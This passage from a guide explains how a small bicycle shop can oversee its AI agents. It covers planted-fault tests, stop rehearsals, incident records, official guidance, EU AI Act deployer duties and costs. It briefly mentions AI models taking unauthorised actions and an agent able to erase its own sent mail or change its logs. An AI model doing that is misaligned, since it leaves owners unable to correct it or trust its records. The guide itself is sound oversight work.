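| Pause the stock agent on a Friday night | A text arrives at 8 a.m. on Saturday |
| Enter a made-up invoice with one digit of a supplier's bank details changed | The accounting program holds the payment |
| Ask for an £80 refund from a private email address | The reply stays in the drafts folder |
| Lower the limit on stock orders to £1 for a night | Every order waits for the owner |
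| Slip a wrong delivery date into the owner's ten replies | The owner spots it |

Lowering the limit is safer than making the agent place an enormous order, because only an ordinary order goes out if the hold fails. Whoever plants a fault also has to remove it afterwards, or the organisation could end up paying a made-up invoice.

The wrong delivery date tests how carefully the owner reads rather than how well the software works. After a year the shop would have about ten results, which is enough to tell careful reading from hardly reading at all but too few to measure a small improvement. If the owner spotted five of the ten, the true share of such errors they catch could still be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

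### The stop rehearsal and the deputy

Every three months, the deputy stops all three agents from a phone, using the printed instructions by the till. The owner watches but doesn't help. The staff then answer a few emails and enter a few invoices by hand to stay in practice. IMDA warns that a business can get into trouble if its agents become unavailable and nobody remembers how to do the work.

The deputy needs separate logins and permission to stop an agent without asking first. If the owner goes away for a fortnight and has no deputy, nobody reads the replies. Wrong delivery dates that began on the first day would probably continue until after the owner came back. The 20 or so held refunds would wait, which is safe but irritating for the customers. IMDA recommends this default, in which the software refuses an action if the person who should approve it is unreachable.

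A deputy who does the owner's checks every Friday will know what a normal day looks like by the time the holiday begins. If both are away, the shop can pause the invoice and stock agents and have someone else read the emails.

### A short incident record

After each failure, the deputy fills in a few lines. For an expired password, the record might read:

- **What happened:** the stock agent stopped running.
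- **Onset:** Saturday 02:00 (known).
- **Recognised:** Saturday 08:40 (known).
- **Who noticed:** the deputy, from the heartbeat text.
- **Working again:** Monday 09:20.
- **Harm:** three missed runs, with orders sent late on Monday.
- **What hid it:** nothing.

The last line comes from Wu, whose reports on the personal assistant separate what started a failure, what made it spread and what hid it. For the wrong delivery dates, the answer would be that employees blamed the courier. Recording this would show why the tally sheet is needed, whereas recording only the cause, a change to the courier's website, would lead just to a repair.

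### Official and professional guidance

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and requiring a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. They say the firm, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and they put containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

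The routine follows most of this, but not the part about sensitive tasks. The invoice agent handles bank details, and the email agent reads customers' home addresses. A stricter owner could have the bookkeeper enter all bank details, but an agent probably could not answer delivery questions without seeing addresses.

The agencies' advice is intended for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and much of it assumes specialist staff. It recommends threat modelling (working out how an attacker might get in), red team exercises (attacking your own systems to find weaknesses) and monitoring everything an agent does, including its internal processes. But any organisation can easily follow the recommendation that an agent should not be able to change its own logs. At the bicycle shop, for example, the email agent's login should not have permission to empty the sent folder.

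IMDA divides responsibility for agents among senior managers, product teams, cyber security teams and users. In a ten-person firm, the owner fills most of these roles. The framework also suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals, because a very low rate may mean that they approve everything without looking. That rate is hard to interpret in a small firm, where there are few proposals to review. If 5% of the shop's refunds should be refused, a perfect reviewer would still approve all 40 in about 13% of months. The planted £80 refund would be a better test of whether the owner is checking, if the owner doesn't know it is coming.

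The advice on OpenClaw is to avoid leaving it unsupervised for long periods. A 64-hour weekend would go against that advice, and even with the Saturday check, the longest gap is still 40 hours. The shop could follow the advice by pausing the email agent every weekend, but about 530 customers would then wait until Monday.

The accountants' body ICAEW has the list that fits the bicycle shop best. Besides narrow access and a named person for each agent, it recommends backups on disconnected drives, a written emergency procedure, and a kill switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own reasoning. An employee can plug in a drive every Friday and unplug it when the backup finishes. The recommended sandbox, a separate test space that resembles the live system, would be harder for the shop to build. Instead, the shop could limit each new agent to writing drafts for the first fortnight and have a person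 send them.

Some guidance for small firms involves more work than the official advice. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) recommends monitoring each agent's behaviour in real time and having a person approve every payment, deletion and email to a customer. At the bicycle shop, approving the emails alone would take more than 23 hours a week. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *AI Best Practices for Small Businesses* goes further, saying that all AI-generated material needs human review. That is sensible for a firm that uses AI to write drafts, but a firm that follows it cannot run an agent unattended.

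The Alliance also reports that 54% of the small business owners it surveyed use AI without formal guidelines. For many firms, a single page listing each agent, its owner and the actions that need a person's approval would be a big improvement. They could start with the checklist in a guide to AI for small businesses from the Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies. According to NCSC-NZ, the guide covers data leaks, unreliable output and weaknesses in suppliers' products.

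The UK's advice is likely to change. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim recommendations, which it said formal guidance would replace (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly (CIR Magazine, *NCSC*). Its earlier advice was to name the responsible people before connecting an agent to real systems (Greenberg, DIGIT).

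### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers of high-risk AI systems. A deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, according to VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026), except for private use. The duties are in Article 26 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out in full. A deployer must:

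- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months;
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
- tell employees before using the system on them at work, and tell people when it makes or helps to make certain decisions about them.

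Article 26 has no exemption for small firms, but it applies only to high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the fields concerned. The bicycle shop's agents answer delivery questions, enter invoices and order brake pads, so the article almost certainly does not cover them. It would probably cover an agent that ranked job applicants for the shop or assessed borrowers for a three-person lender. Some cases remain uncertain, and the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

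These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amendment postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

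According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a firm needs more than an organisational chart to prove oversight. It has to show who reviews the system, what they may decide, what makes them step in, whom they tell, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A small recruitment agency that adopted a routine like the bicycle shop's could show most of this through its named people, written limits and incident records. It would still have to ask its vendor about the logs, because some vendors keep them for less than the required six months.

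### Do the checks cost more than the agents save?

The routine takes 130 minutes of the owner's time a week, or about 113 hours a year. At £20 an hour, that costs about £2,250. One delivery failure and one bank-details failure would together cost £2,520 without the routine and £140 with it, a saving of £2,380. The routine therefore roughly breaks even if each failure happens once a year, assuming that no supplier returns a wrong payment and that empty shelves cost nothing. If the owner's time is worth £40 an hour, each failure would have to happen about twice a year for the routine to break even, and in a year without failures the checks would save nothing.

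This calculation leaves out the large, rare losses that the holds prevent, such as a £125,000 payment for a £1,250 invoice. It also needs to be compared with the time the agents save. If a person needs three minutes to answer an email, the email agent alone saves 70 hours a week, and the whole routine takes about 3% of that.

If an agent saves two hours a week but needs two hours of checking, it saves no time overall, and the organisation should limit it to drafts or stop using it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all.

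Reading ten emails a day costs about £870 a year and saves £580 each time it catches a delivery fault, so it pays for itself only if it catches at least three faults every two years or so. The holds and the heartbeat check cost much less and prevent more. Wu has a standing rule that removing complexity takes priority over adding protection. A shop that adds a check after every incident could similarly look for an old one to drop each time.

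### Should the vendor do the checking?

A vendor can repair a fault once for thousands of customers. It has engineers, some of them probably on duty at night, and it knows when it has changed the model. It seems wasteful for thousands of shop owners to test the same alarm, and unfair to blame them for software they did not write. Wu's four plausible failures support this view. In each, the model worked as expected from its training, and the fault lay in the surrounding software, most of which the vendor writes in a commercial agent.

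Vendors should therefore provide the holds, limits, logs and stop buttons, but an owner can't assume that vendors have tested them well. Of the 30 leading agents in the AI Agent Index, 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no testing by outsiders, according to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. Vendors may have evaluated some of the 25 without publishing the results, but a customer cannot tell which.

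Before buying an agent, the Cyber Readiness Institute suggests asking questions such as whether the agent has its own login or uses the owner's, whether the owner can require approval for particular actions, and how the vendor watches for unusual behaviour. It also recommends looking for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. The report would not show whether the agent does its job correctly, such as interpreting a shop's returns policy.

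The shop will still have to do some checks itself even if the vendor is excellent, because only the shop knows that Hartley Cycles and Hartley Cycle Parts are different firms, or that there are 40 brake pads on the shelf. For everything else, the shop can replace its own check with the vendor's once the vendor's check has caught a planted fault.

### Will better models make the routine unnecessary?

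AI models are improving fast, so a routine designed around today's mistakes could soon be out of date. If the share of wrong replies fell from 2% to 0.02%, the email agent would send one wrong reply about every 25 days. An owner who read ten random replies a day would take 1,000 days on average to spot one, and nearly all of that reading would be wasted. The objection is right about reading, which takes the most time of any part of the routine and is the part that better models do most to replace.

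The owner would need good evidence before they stopped reading replies. If they read 600 random replies over 12 weeks and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or two wrong replies a day, because even a careful reader misses about half of the errors. A vendor's announcement of a better model is even weaker evidence, because the shop's mix of questions may be unusual.

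Many failures also have little to do with the model. An expired password or a missing line in a schedule stops an agent whatever model it uses. A better model might have recognised that "HTTP Error 400" was not news about Hugging Face, but it would not have repaired the backup that the Mac's privacy settings blocked for 60 days. Wu found that new silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate while the safeguards multiplied, although the study lasted only eight weeks.

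Firms will probably give better agents more to do. An owner who has seen a year of correct invoices may let the agent release payments. Errors would be rarer, but each one would send money without anyone checking the payment first. As the models improve, the owner could cut the daily reading first and keep the heartbeat check, the stop rehearsal and the holds on irreversible actions.
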